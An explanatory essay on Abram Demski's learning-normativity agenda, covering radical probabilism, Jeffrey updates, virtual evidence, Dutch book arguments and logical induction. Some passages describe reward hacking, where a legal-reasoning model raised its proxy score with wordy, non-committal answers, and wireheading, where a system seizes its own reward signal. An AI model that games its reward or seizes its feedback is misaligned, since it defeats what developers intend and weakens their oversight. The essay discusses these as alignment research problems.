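# Logical induction and radical probabilism in Abram Demski's work on learning normativity

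## The problem: learning what is correct when no feedback is certain

In November 2020, Abram Demski proposed learning normativity, a research agenda in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. People teach by example, correction, rule and reward, and they sometimes make mistakes with each. Demski wants a system that learns what is correct from all this feedback without treating any piece of it as final, and that can also revise how it interprets the feedback. The proposal draws on two theories of belief. Radical probabilism, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, lets beliefs change without any proposition becoming certain. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences as if they were market prices.

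Demski was completing a PhD in computer science at the University of Southern California when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced him as a new researcher. He is best known for *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey he wrote with Garrabrant of what makes it hard for an agent to reason well about a world it is part of. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he is now a research scientist at AFFINE and works on when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

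The first relevant post, *Radical Probabilism*, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 18 August 2020. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described it as an overview of good reasoning without Bayesian updating. *Learning Normativity* followed in November and set out the agenda. A companion philosophical post, *Normativity*, published on 18 November, argued that one can keep questioning what "should" means without ever reaching a fixed foundation. Demski later placed the November posts at the start of a sequence, *Pointing at Normativity*, which now also includes *Complete Feedback* and *Judgements*.

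Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense of "should". The term also covers correct reasoning about what is correct, which causes most of the difficulty.

### Beliefs, losses and proxies

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief. *Realism and Rationality* summarizes their doctrine as the view that degrees of belief ought to obey the axioms of probability and change by Bayes' rule.

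Suppose a system is learning grammar from essays that a teacher has marked. Before it looks at the marks, it gives one sentence a 20% probability of being ungrammatical, which is its prior. It also believes that the teacher underlines 90% of ungrammatical sentences and, by mistake, 10% of grammatical ones. These are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one thing on the assumption of another. Then it sees that the teacher underlined the sentence. Out of 100 such sentences, 20 are ungrammatical and the teacher underlines 18 of them, while 80 are grammatical and the teacher underlines 8. So 18 of the 26 underlined sentences are ungrammatical, and the system's belief should rise from 20% to about 69%. This is a Bayesian update, in which the new belief equals the old conditional probability given evidence that the system now treats as certain. Here the system is certain only that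 the underline is there, and remains unsure whether the teacher was right.

Most machine learning systems are trained to reduce a loss function, a formula that scores how far an output is from the desired one. A reward is the same idea with the sign reversed. Writing a formula for what people want is hard, so some researchers favour value learning, in which the system starts out uncertain about human values and infers them from evidence such as people's choices.

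Whatever the formula measures is usually a proxy for what its designers care about. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to fail once someone optimises it hard. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example, in which a model can give three answers to a prompt and the reward mixes true acceptability (weight 0.6) with an irrelevant feature (weight 0.4):

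| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward is informative on the model's ordinary output, because A has both a higher reward and higher acceptability than B, and C rarely appears. But a model that maximises the reward always gives C, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

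Something similar happened in practice to the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026). During training, its proxy score rose while its accuracy fell. By the end, its responses were wordier and had more citations and jargon, but did not commit to an answer. How much harm comes from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which hard optimisation first stops helping and then does harm as very large errors become more common relative to very good outcomes.

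### How children learn a language

Demski's main example in *Learning Normativity* is language. There is, to some degree, a right way to use English, but nobody has a complete and reliable description of it.

What people commonly say is one very good source of evidence about correct usage, but people make slips and typos, and a learner who copied everything would copy those too. Children pick up some mistakes, but they mostly learn to tell mistakes from correct usage, which Demski compares to throwing out data that is probably wrong.

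Fluent speakers are also better at judging whether a sentence is correct than at producing correct sentences, which is why people often catch their own errors just after making them. Demski thinks this ability can help speakers improve, because a speaker who can recognise an error can generate her own training signal. However, these judgements are sometimes mistaken.

Native speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state, and much of linguistics consists of trying to find them. The rules people can state hold in typical cases and help in teaching, although children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them any rules. Correct usage could in principle differ from common usage, from speakers' judgments and from the stated rules, yet nearly everyone learns it.

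This separates the agenda from imitation learning, which aims to reproduce what people do, and from value learning. Norms come out of a complicated negotiation between people, so Demski sees no reason to expect them to maximise some fixed set of values. English spelling, for example, is correct because people settled on it, and few would say that it maximises anything.

In 2020 Demski illustrated the limits of imitation with GPT, OpenAI's family of text-generating models. GPT "is trained exclusively to imitate", he wrote, "so it should never exceed human performance", even though people could recognise better-than-human writing by its spelling, arguments or accuracy. GPT was trained that way at the time, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers now also train models to maximise rewards from human annotations, AI labels or programs that check answers.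 The training method therefore no longer implies a limit at human performance, but each of these rewards is a proxy for what developers want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect learned reward can eventually lower performance, as measured by a stronger reward model.

A commenter on *Learning Normativity* wondered whether rules fail to capture a language only because the language changes. If French stopped changing, the commenter suggested, the Académie française, the official authority on French usage, could probably write down a decent set of rules. Demski replied that the problem would remain even if usage were frozen today. Statistics of usage would not capture the rules perfectly. People could add to what the statistics show, but they would leave some rules out and get others wrong.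 They would also have more to say about how to reason well about the rules. Demski conceded that if people keep correcting their usage and their opinions about it, the result looks a lot like a changing language, and that people would probably agree that a language ought to adapt.

In a June 2021 review, Jérémy, writing with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objected that language as a whole has no single correct usage to learn. Newspapers differ in how they want facts handled, and what fiction readers will accept varies by genre and by reader. Prescriptive rules often serve as social signals. On this view, a system with superhuman language skills would outperform people at many tasks, each with its own norms, rather than come closer to one ideal English. This seems right about language, and it counts against any reading of Demski on which all the evidence reflects one hidden standard. It is a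 much weaker objection to his point that no feedback is certain, since an editor at one newspaper also teaches its house style through fallible corrections and incomplete rules. The reviewers considered the worry about uncertain feedback valid.

Demski may not need a single standard. Another commenter suggested aiming for a mechanism that nobody can expect to improve on, and Demski agreed. If people could say what some other mechanism does better, they could tell the system, and it would take that into account.

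### Learning without a gold standard

In statistics, a gold standard is a measure that researchers treat as accurate enough to judge other estimates against. Language learners have no such standard, but Demski notes that this is not a major problem for a strict Bayesian system, which takes data X and a question Y and computes the probability of Y given X, however noisy X is.

However, this works only with the right prior, which includes the right beliefs about how the data came about. In the marking example, the figure of 69% depended on the teacher wrongly underlining 10% of good sentences. Demski remarks that his own feedback might be worse right before lunch. If a hungry teacher wrongly underlines 40%, the same underline should take the system only to 36%. A Bayesian system can handle this if its prior already allows for hungry teachers and every other way feedback goes wrong. Demski thinks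 learning such a prior from people would get "99% of the way", but people do not fully endorse their own reactions, so some of what the system learned would be wrong by their own standards. The post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* goes further, arguing that a prior over preferences is of little use and that nearly the whole problem is how to update it.

Demski splits the lack of a gold standard into two problems, and calls the first "no perfect feedback". Whether people give labels, demonstrations, sample inferences or any other kind of feedback, some of it will be wrong. One partial remedy is to give feedback with less than full certainty, through Jeffrey updates or virtual evidence, so that later evidence can outweigh it. Demski also wants feedback to be reinterpretable, so that the system can later revise its view of what the feedback meant and how reliable it was.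 For example, when people call something "weird", they often mean that it is unusual and sometimes that it is bad, and the system should be able to work out later which they meant. Similarly, if people have labelled many foods as fruit or vegetable and the system comes to regard the distinction as useless, it should still keep the information that the labels carried.

The second problem, "no perfect loss function", is that no fixed formula can score the system's learning if the system has to learn what feedback means.

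### The regress

Demski expects designers to fail if they try to write down human values directly, because nobody knows what to write and because optimizing for any written version would make it a poor measure of those values (Goodhart's law).

The designers might instead have the system learn the values, but then they must specify how it learns, and a mistake there is serious. One danger is wireheading, where a system seizes control of its own reward signal. In the comments, Demski explains why reward learning can lead to it: the model that best predicts reward is one that identifies reward with the physical button that delivers it, while the designers wanted the system to treat reward as a sign of what people value. Manipulation has a similar source. A model that equates human values with whatever the feedback indicates will predict the feedback well, but it excludes the possibility that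 someone has corrupted the feedback.

Even without these dangers, behaviour is not enough to determine values. A person who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and the same moves fit both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that no amount of observed behaviour uniquely separates what an agent wants from how it plans. A preference for simple explanations does not fix this, so some assumptions about what counts as good or rational have to come from outside the observations.

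Designers could then have the system learn those assumptions, and so learn how to learn values. But that learning also needs a loss function, so the same question arises one level up. Demski thinks each step is still useful, because people can supply a rough loss function and some useful feedback at any given level. In a later post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he points out that they cannot do this for infinitely many levels, so lessons from one level must carry over to the others. His example of a lesson that applies almost everywhere is Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. He hopes to collapse all the levels into one learner.

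Jérémy doubted that this stops the regress, because something would still have to give feedback on how the system applies Occam's razor. A single level that accepts feedback about itself would depend heavily on its starting prior, and two such systems might never agree about what the feedback meant. The reviewers accepted these as open problems, which is reasonable for a research agenda, but the dependence on a good start is a weakness. Demski himself says the system must begin in a benign state, because it could otherwise interpret its feedback malignly.

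### What the agenda asks for

*Learning Normativity* ends its argument with nine requirements:

- The system can learn even though any one piece of feedback may be corrupt.
- People can give feedback with a stated degree of uncertainty.
- The system can reinterpret feedback it has already received.
- No loss function, at any level, counts as perfect.
- Learning takes place at every level, including learning how to learn.
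- The levels share what they learn.
- People can give process-level feedback, which concerns how the system reached an answer.
- That feedback can reach the whole process, with no separate overseer that is itself exempt.
- The system generalises from process-level feedback to ways of thinking that nobody has yet judged.

Process-level feedback is included because some faults do not show in a system's answers. For example, a person may be able to identify manipulative reasoning without finding anything wrong in the final answer.

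The last requirement is hard for a Bayesian system to meet. Suppose a system gives three hypotheses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a person rules out the first because it is malign. The other two probabilities must then sum to 100%, so they rise to 60% and 40%. The second hypothesis gains probability even if it is nearly a copy of the first, when the person's judgement should have counted against it. Demski then looked for a Bayesian model that generalises properly, but he left open the possibility that Bayesian learning does not capture this kind of feedback very well.

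## Radical probabilism: changing beliefs without certain evidence

Richard Jeffrey came to probability from logical positivism, a movement that tried to base knowledge on logic and observation. He recounts in *Curriculum Vitae* that positivism led him to study with the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, and that his own view grew out of this training. He set out much of that view in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and called it radical probabilism in *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992).

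Jeffrey's name for the opposing view was dogmatic probabilism. In his post on LessWrong, Demski breaks that view into five assumptions:

1. Dynamic belief: a rational agent can have different beliefs at different times.
2. Static rationality: at any one time, its beliefs obey the axioms of probability.
3. Empiricism: it changes its beliefs only because of observations, meaning propositions that it learns.
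4. Dogmatism of perception: once it learns an observation, it gives that observation a probability of 100%.
5. Rigidity: learning a proposition leaves every probability conditional on that proposition unchanged.

Assumptions 4 and 5 imply that learning is a Bayesian update. In the marking example, the system became certain of the underline (assumption 4) and kept its conditional probability of 69% (assumption 5), so its new belief had to be 69%. Assumption 3 rules out any other change in belief.

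The "dogmatic" view is a standard one, though the name sounds hostile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls almost the same rule the Simple Principle of Conditionalization. It adds that many Bayesians limit the rule's scope and that some follow Jeffrey in allowing uncertain evidence.

Jeffrey keeps the first two assumptions and rejects the other three as general requirements, though he accepts that they sometimes hold. As Richard Bradley explains in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, a Bayesian update is appropriate when experience makes some proposition certain and leaves conditional beliefs unchanged. Demski thinks giving up certainty is the least important of Jeffrey's changes, since a radical probabilist can still be certain of some things. Giving up empiricism and rigidity matters more, because a rational agent may then change its beliefs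 in any way except raising a probability from zero.

### Evidence that nobody can put into words

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey asks what new evidence people are supposed to update on. He writes that the senses are "not telegraph lines" that deliver sentences about the world. He borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, in which a listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. She knows the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. After hearing the voice, she is 90% sure it is Gielgud.

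Something definite in the sound justified this change, but the listener cannot describe it, and she would not recognise the right description if someone else wrote it. She could update on everything that has just become certain for her, but Jeffrey thinks this would usually leave too much out. He also denies that she is irrational, because people recognise faces, handwriting and food in the same way.

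In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes how he and his wife met Mayor Dinkins on Broadway. They noticed police and cameramen, a slight man with a moustache shook their hands, and by the end they had no doubt who he was. But the clues Jeffrey could state were uncertain, since all these people might have been actors.

Demski presents the dispute as an imaginary dialogue. A dogmatic probabilist looks at a cloth in dim light, becomes 80% confident that it is red, and insists that this confidence must rest on some observation he is certain of. Jeffrey asks him to name the observation. He cannot be certain that he was looking at a cloth. He can be certain that he had some experience, but that gives him no reason to think the cloth is red. He has no detailed knowledge of the light that reached his eyes, and his retinas and brain add noise as they process the signal.

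This is good evidence that people often cannot state what they have observed, but weaker evidence about ideal reasoners. The dogmatic probabilist in the dialogue suspects that Jeffrey is only describing human fallibility. Jeffrey answers that his theory covers uncertain observations, whatever causes the uncertainty. The dogmatic probabilist remains unconvinced and says he would never design an AI that way.

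### The Dutch book for Bayesian updating

Bayesians argue that any non-Bayesian way of updating is irrational. Their argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to an agent but together lose it money whatever happens.

Here is an invented example. An agent thinks that E is 50% likely, and that if E is true, H is 80% likely. However, it plans to give H a probability of only 60% once it learns E. A bookie who knows about this plan can offer three bets:

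- Today, the agent pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if H is true, with a refund if E is false.
- Today, the agent also bets 10 cents on E at even odds.
- If E turns out to be true, the bookie buys the ticket back for 60 cents, which the agent now considers a fair price.

The agent loses 10 cents overall whether or not E is true. If E is true, it loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 10 on the side bet. If E is false, it gets its refund and loses the side bet.

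The bookie could arrange this only because he knew whether the agent's belief would end up above or below 80%. Suppose instead that nobody, including the agent, knows whether learning E will move its belief in H to 65% or to 95%. If the belief moves to 95%, the agent sells its ticket at a profit and the same three bets earn it 25 cents. If the bookie takes the other side of the ticket, he loses when the belief moves to 65%.

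Demski considers this a major flaw in the argument. A bookie who knows more than the agent can always take its money, even if the agent is rational, so a fair bookie must know no more than the agent does. The argument therefore shows only that if an agent knows how it will update, its update should be Bayesian. Even this conclusion assumes that observations are certain. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that a planned update should be rigid.

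The dogmatic probabilist can reasonably object that an AI system updates by some formula, and formulas are predictable. Demski replies that an agent often cannot anticipate the result of a computation before running it to the end, so its beliefs can change unpredictably as it thinks longer. He says that without such cases he cannot imagine being very interested in the theory. So for artificial systems, much of the case against this Dutch book depends on an agent's uncertainty about the results of its own reasoning, which was not what motivated Jeffrey.

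### Today's belief and tomorrow's

An agent that changes its mind in unplanned ways still has to obey a rule about its expectations. Its belief today must equal the expected value of its belief tomorrow:

P<sub>n</sub>(X) = E<sub>n</sub>[P<sub>m</sub>(X)]

Here P<sub>n</sub>(X) is the agent's probability for X today, and P<sub>m</sub>(X) is its probability for X on a later day. E<sub>n</sub> is the average of the values P<sub>m</sub>(X) might take, weighted by how likely the agent considers each value today.

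Demski defends the rule with another Dutch book. Suppose an agent assigns X a probability of 70% today but expects to assign it 60% on average tomorrow (the numbers are invented). For 70 cents, a bookie sells the agent a ticket worth $1 if X is true. He also pays the agent 60 cents for a certificate that will pay him tomorrow's probability of X in dollars. The next day, he collects on the certificate and spends exactly that amount to buy back the ticket. He keeps 10 cents, whatever the agent's new probability for X.

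This argument avoids the flaw in the earlier one because the bookie needs to know only the agent's current expectation of what it will believe tomorrow, not what it will actually believe. Bookies in Dutch book arguments normally have access to an agent's current beliefs.

A similar rule applies to evidence. If the agent will find out whether E is true, its expected belief in H after learning E should equal its current probability for H given E. Demski warns that this version may need extra conditions. The agent that might move to either 65% or 95% satisfies the rule if it considers the two equally likely, since they average 80%.

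An ordinary Bayesian follows these rules because of how she updates. To show what the rules mean when the update rule is unknown, Demski imagines a perfectly Bayesian roommate. You hear some of her opinions but don't see everything she sees, so you can't fully explain why her beliefs change. You can still expect them not to drift in a direction she could have predicted. Jeffrey proposes judging beliefs in this way without assuming that hidden observations explain every change.

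On its own, the rule about expected belief is weak, since an agent whose beliefs jumped at random could satisfy it if the jumps averaged out. Brian Skyrms's *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* gets more from the same approach. According to Demski, it starts from coherence over time, derives the ordinary laws of probability from it, and proves a stronger condition of trust in one's own future beliefs. Logical induction also requires beliefs to eventually settle down and become calibrated. One reader complained that without such additions not much of Bayesianism is left, which is fair as far as guidance on how to update goes.

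### Jeffrey updates

Jeffrey did offer a formula for some cases. Suppose experience changes the probability of B to c, which may be less than 100%, and leaves the probabilities conditional on B and on not-B unchanged. Then the new probability of any other proposition A is:

P<sub>new</sub>(A) = c × P<sub>old</sub>(A | B) + (1 − c) × P<sub>old</sub>(A | not B)

This is a Jeffrey update. If c is 100%, it becomes a Bayesian update.

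Jeffrey applies it to the Shakespeare recording by asking whether the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this is very likely if the reader is Olivier and unlikely if he is Gielgud. If we put these probabilities at 95% and 5%, her initial probability is 50%. Once she is 90% sure that she is hearing Gielgud, it falls to 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5%, or 14%. She learned nothing new about either man's love life from the voice, so rigidity is a reasonable assumption here.

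Jeffrey proves that the formula is correct exactly when rigidity holds, and he does not recommend it where rigidity fails. Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) describes one way rigidity can fail, in which someone learns that a proposition is true and also changes her view of what makes it true. For instance, the way a teacher learns that Anna or Ben passed an exam might make it more likely that Anna passed than that Ben did. Bradley adds a rule called Adams conditioning and argues that some reasonable changes of belief fit none of the known rules.

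One can always make rigidity hold by dividing the possibilities so finely that no further distinctions remain and choosing a new probability for each. In that sense, every change of belief is a Jeffrey update. But the formula then adds nothing to the probabilities already chosen, and Jeffrey remarks that using it this way amounts to starting from scratch.

Jeffrey updates also have an awkward property, which Demski shows with two correlated propositions, A and B. At the start, there is a 30% probability that both are true, 20% that only A is true, 20% that only B is true, and 30% that neither is true. Each proposition therefore has a probability of 50%.

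Setting P(B) to 60% raises the probabilities of the two cases in which B is true from 30% and 20% to 36% and 24%, and lowers the other two to 16% and 24%. Because A and B are correlated, this also raises P(A) from 50% to 52%. The second column of numbers below shows the result of then setting P(A) to 60%, and the third shows the result of setting P(A) first and P(B) second.

| | Start | Jeffrey: B, then A | Jeffrey: A, then B | Virtual evidence, either order |
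| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 30% | 41.54% | 41.54% | about 43% |
| B only | 20% | 20% | 18.46% | about 19% |
| A only | 20% | 18.46% | 20% | about 19% |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 20% | about 19% |

The proposition updated last ends at exactly 60%, while the other has risen to 61.54%. This is because raising a probability from 52% to 60% takes less evidence than raising it from 50% to 60%, so the later update is weaker.

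This is a problem if the two updates represent information that arrived in an arbitrary order. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider someone who reads two newspaper columns and adjusts her opinions after each. She ends up with the same information whichever she reads first, so her final opinions should be the same. They show that this requirement strongly favours one way of merging her opinion with a columnist's, which is different from averaging the two.

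### Virtual evidence

Demski says that Jeffrey regarded this dependence on order as a bug, and that examples like it led him to another method, which Demski calls virtual evidence. The person giving virtual evidence supplies only a likelihood ratio, not a final probability. The ratio is a measure of how much more strongly the evidence favours one possibility than another. No proposition has to describe what anyone observed.

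Applying a ratio of 3:2 in favour of B means multiplying the probabilities of the cases in which B is true by 3 and the others by 2, then rescaling them to sum to 100%. In Demski's example this gives 36%, 24%, 16% and 24%, the same as the first Jeffrey update. Applying 3:2 in favour of A then gives about 43%, 19%, 19% and 19%. Doing the two updates in the opposite order gives the same result, because numbers can be multiplied in any order.

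The method uses ratios because multiplying the probabilities themselves can give a total above 100%. Raising B from 50% to 60% multiplies its probability by 1.2 and that of not-B by 0.8. Applying the same two factors to A at 52% would give 62.4% for A and 38.4% for not-A, a total of 100.8%. Jeffrey himself once made a mistake with factors of this kind when trying to make successive updates independent of order. According to Wagner, Jeffrey worked out the correct treatment after learning of the error.

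The computer scientist Judea Pearl also preferred virtual evidence to Jeffrey's formula. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) describes the difference mathematically. Pearl's method raises the expected value of the evidence, while Jeffrey's reduces the divergence between one's beliefs and a target distribution. This fits how people would use them, since a Jeffrey update sets a belief to a stated value, while virtual evidence raises or lowers it.

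Virtual evidence is useful for combining expert opinions, the main subject of Jeffrey's late essay *Epistemology Probabilized* (2001). In Demski's example, you want to know whether an ancient artefact comes from Earth or from aliens, and your odds are 3:1 for Earth. A metallurgist runs tests that you do not understand and reports a ratio of 4:1 for Earth. An anthropologist studies the style and reports 1:2. Multiplying your odds by both ratios gives 6:1 for Earth. This works only if the two judgements are independent of each other and of what you already knew, and if the experts report the strength of their evidence rather than their final opinions, which would mix in their starting assumptions.

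### The Bayesian reply

A commenter on Demski's post gave a good defense of ordinary Bayesian updating. The commenter argued that a system looking at a cloth can be certain that its inference algorithm received a particular message, and update on that, without being certain of anything about the cloth. Suppose its camera sends the message "red" for 80% of red cloths and 20% of others. If red was as likely as not beforehand, the message raises the system's probability that the cloth is red to 80%, the same as in the dialogue. The system in the marking example also updated this way, when it was certain of the underline but unsure about the teacher.

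The Jeffrey character in Demski's dialogue would say that the message may degrade further on its way through the system. The commenter replied that the updating machinery has to begin somewhere, and that if messages degrade beyond that point, the system is no longer a Bayesian updater. Demski was not sure how Jeffrey would answer. He likes the idea of doing without such a boundary, but he has not seen Jeffrey provide a way to do it.

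Demski's better answer is that the system then has to model every source of error explicitly. Bayesian learning has good guarantees only if the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and a system that is part of the world cannot fully model it. The commenter thought modelling one more source of error was only a matter of degree, but found the point about missing hypotheses convincing.

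The commenter is right that the system can be certain of receiving a label, because the label reaches the computer as a definite record. But nobody can write down every way people come to give wrong labels, so Demski's objection holds on that point.

*Bayes rules all* (Gyenis 2014) makes the Bayesian reply formal by showing that Jeffrey's way of learning is a special case of Bayesian learning if the set of propositions is allowed to grow. In the comments, Demski accepted a similar trick, where the system adds a proposition recording that it received a certain piece of virtual evidence and then updates on that proposition. His reservation is that the system must first decide how strong the evidence is and then give the new proposition matching likelihoods, so Bayes' rule describes the resulting change in belief but does not determine its size.

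### Labels that carry a strength

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski gives an example of uncertain feedback in which a person uses a Jeffrey update to label an image as 90% likely to be a cat, 9% likely to be a dog, and 1% likely to be something else. If the system instead became certain that the image showed a cat, no later Bayesian update could make it less certain.

A Jeffrey label fixes the final probability, however, so the person giving it has to know what that probability should be, and Demski expects this to be a big problem in practice. It can also waste information. If the system was already 97% confident that an image showed a cat, a 90% label would lower its confidence to 90%, and the same label from a second person would then change nothing. With virtual evidence, people give only the direction and strength of the evidence, and two independent labels of 9:1 combine to 81:1. Teachers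 could also attach strengths to abstract statements, including statements about how to think, which Demski suggests may be important for AI safety.

An invented example shows how later evidence can outweigh a label. A system gives even odds that an answer is good. A labeller marks it "good" with a strength of 4:1, which raises the system's probability that the answer is good to 80%. The system then finds evidence against the answer, with a strength of 1:8. Multiplying 4:1 by 1:8 gives odds of 1:2, so its probability falls to about 33%.

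Now suppose the system discovers that the labeller marked every answer "good" without reading it. The label carried no information, so the system should remove the factor of 4:1, leaving odds of 1:8, or a probability of about 11%. But after a virtual evidence update, the system has only the current odds of 1:2, with no record of which part came from the label or what the labeller meant by it. Engineers could log every label and divide out the bad ones later, but they would also need a method for deciding which labels to reinterpret, and how.

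A Bayesian system that had recorded the label itself could reach 1:8 by ordinary updating, but only if its prior already allowed for such labellers, as with the hungry teacher. Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence let people give weak feedback, but Demski concludes that these methods do not make feedback reinterpretable.

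## Logical induction: beliefs as market prices

Radical probabilism gives no general procedure for changing beliefs. Logical induction, which Demski also calls Garrabrant induction, gives one.

### Logical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will print when you know its program. If the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to look at the coin, but if the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, you only have to do the calculation. The second kind is logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from things you already know.

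Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Since that is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. If a reasoner is less sure, a bookie who has done the calculation can offer her bets that she will accept and lose.

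Demski objected to the Dutch book for Bayesian updating because the bookie knew more than the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with a similar problem by limiting how much computation the bookies can do.

### The market

A logical inductor gives every sentence in a formal language a price between $0 and $1 and revises the prices each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Traders can buy or sell at the current price.

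Each day, the deductive process outputs a finite list of proven sentences, which includes everything on the earlier lists. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

The traders take the place of the bookies. Each day, a trader places orders that depend on the prices up to and including that day's. It has to be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It doesn't have to assess which sentences are true. For example, a trader might only compare the price of each sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

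A trader exploits the market if it has unlimited possible gains but limited possible losses. By day n, the deductive process has output a set of sentences. An assignment of true or false to all sentences is allowed on day n if it makes every sentence in that set true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each allowed assignment gives a value to the trader's cash and shares on that day. Formally, the trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all allowed assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

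This definition counts some profits on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. The deductive process then outputs "A or B". At least one of A and B is true in every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence has a proof.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Any market that meets it is a logical inductor.

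### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion for any deductive process. On day n, it does roughly the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders.
2. It gives each trader a range of budgets, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget allows.
3. It adds the results together into one combined trader, with less weight on later traders and larger budgets.
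4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The gains allowed in step 4 add up to less than $1 over all time, so the combined trader never exploits the market. But if any single trader exploited it, the combined trader would too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader and its other parts can lose only a limited amount. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

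The prices in step 4 depend on trades that depend on the prices, but Brouwer's fixed point theorem shows that suitable prices exist if the combined trader's orders change continuously with the prices. The theorem is applied to a rule that raises a price when the trader would buy at it and lowers it when the trader would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Some set of prices must be left unchanged by this rule. At those prices the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can earn it a profit. The algorithm tries one set of prices after another until it finds one close enough to these.

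All traders must therefore place orders that change continuously with the prices. This also allows stable prices for sentences like "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. With gradual orders, a logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents.

The algorithm is much too slow to use, and "Logical Induction" says that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime". No logical inductor has a computable limit on how long it takes to recognise a provable sentence. If we could compute, for any sentence, the deadlines by which its price would pass 90 cents, 99 cents and so on if it were provable, we could test the sentence by searching for a proof while watching its price. The search would find a proof if there was one, and otherwise the price would settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline.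 We could then determine whether any given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no algorithm can do.

### Beliefs that settle down

The price a logical inductor assigns to a sentence eventually settles toward a single value. Suppose instead that the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 40 cents, sell it once the price was above 60, and repeat, earning more than 20 cents each round. The trader would never hold more than one share, so it would never risk more than 40 cents, but its profits would grow without limit. The logical induction criterion rules out unlimited profit from limited risk. The trader doesn't need to predict the swings, because it only reacts to current prices. The same argument works for any other pair of thresholds, so the price must converge.

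In the full proof, the trader buys and sells gradually. It starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and has a full share by 40. It starts selling when the price rises above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. Each round of buying and selling earns at least 10 cents.

Bayesian updating does not guarantee this. In a LessWrong post, Demski imagines a Bayesian who considers only two hypotheses about a coin. Suppose her hypotheses are that it lands heads 1/3 of the time and that it does so 2/3 of the time, that she starts out thinking them equally likely, and that the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles her odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so her belief depends only on how far heads are ahead of tails. Heads will almost surely be ten ahead infinitely often, and so will tails. She therefore never stops switching between being more than 99.9% sure of one hypothesis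 and more than 99.9% sure of the other.

Her prior gave a fair coin no probability, so one could object that she needs a better prior. Demski again answers that an agent cannot fully model a world it is part of. For example, two agents playing rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other's moves and win. A prior that allows for every bias would handle the fair coin, but it would fail on a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, because its forecasts would swing between about 17% and 83%. One could add this pattern to the prior too, but Demski is not sure whether such repairs would eventually handle every counterexample.

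This last coin differs slightly, because each toss is a new sentence and the convergence theorem is about the price of a single sentence. A logical inductor would still learn to predict it, because an efficient trader can work out where each run ends and would keep making money until the prices followed the pattern.

### Calibration and self-trust

Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. Suppose a program can efficiently list a series of sentences that the deductive process will eventually settle. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80% approaches a fixed value, that value is about 80%. Demski points out that Bayes' rule does not ensure this. If things happen 90% of the time when an agent says 80%, a bookie can bet on them at 85:15 and profit in the long run. The bookie risks some money, so this is not a Dutch book in the usual sense, but the logical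 induction criterion also rules it out.

The guarantee is weaker if the proportion never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of pi. A reasoner who gives every sentence 50% is doing as well as she can, but she will often look badly calibrated.

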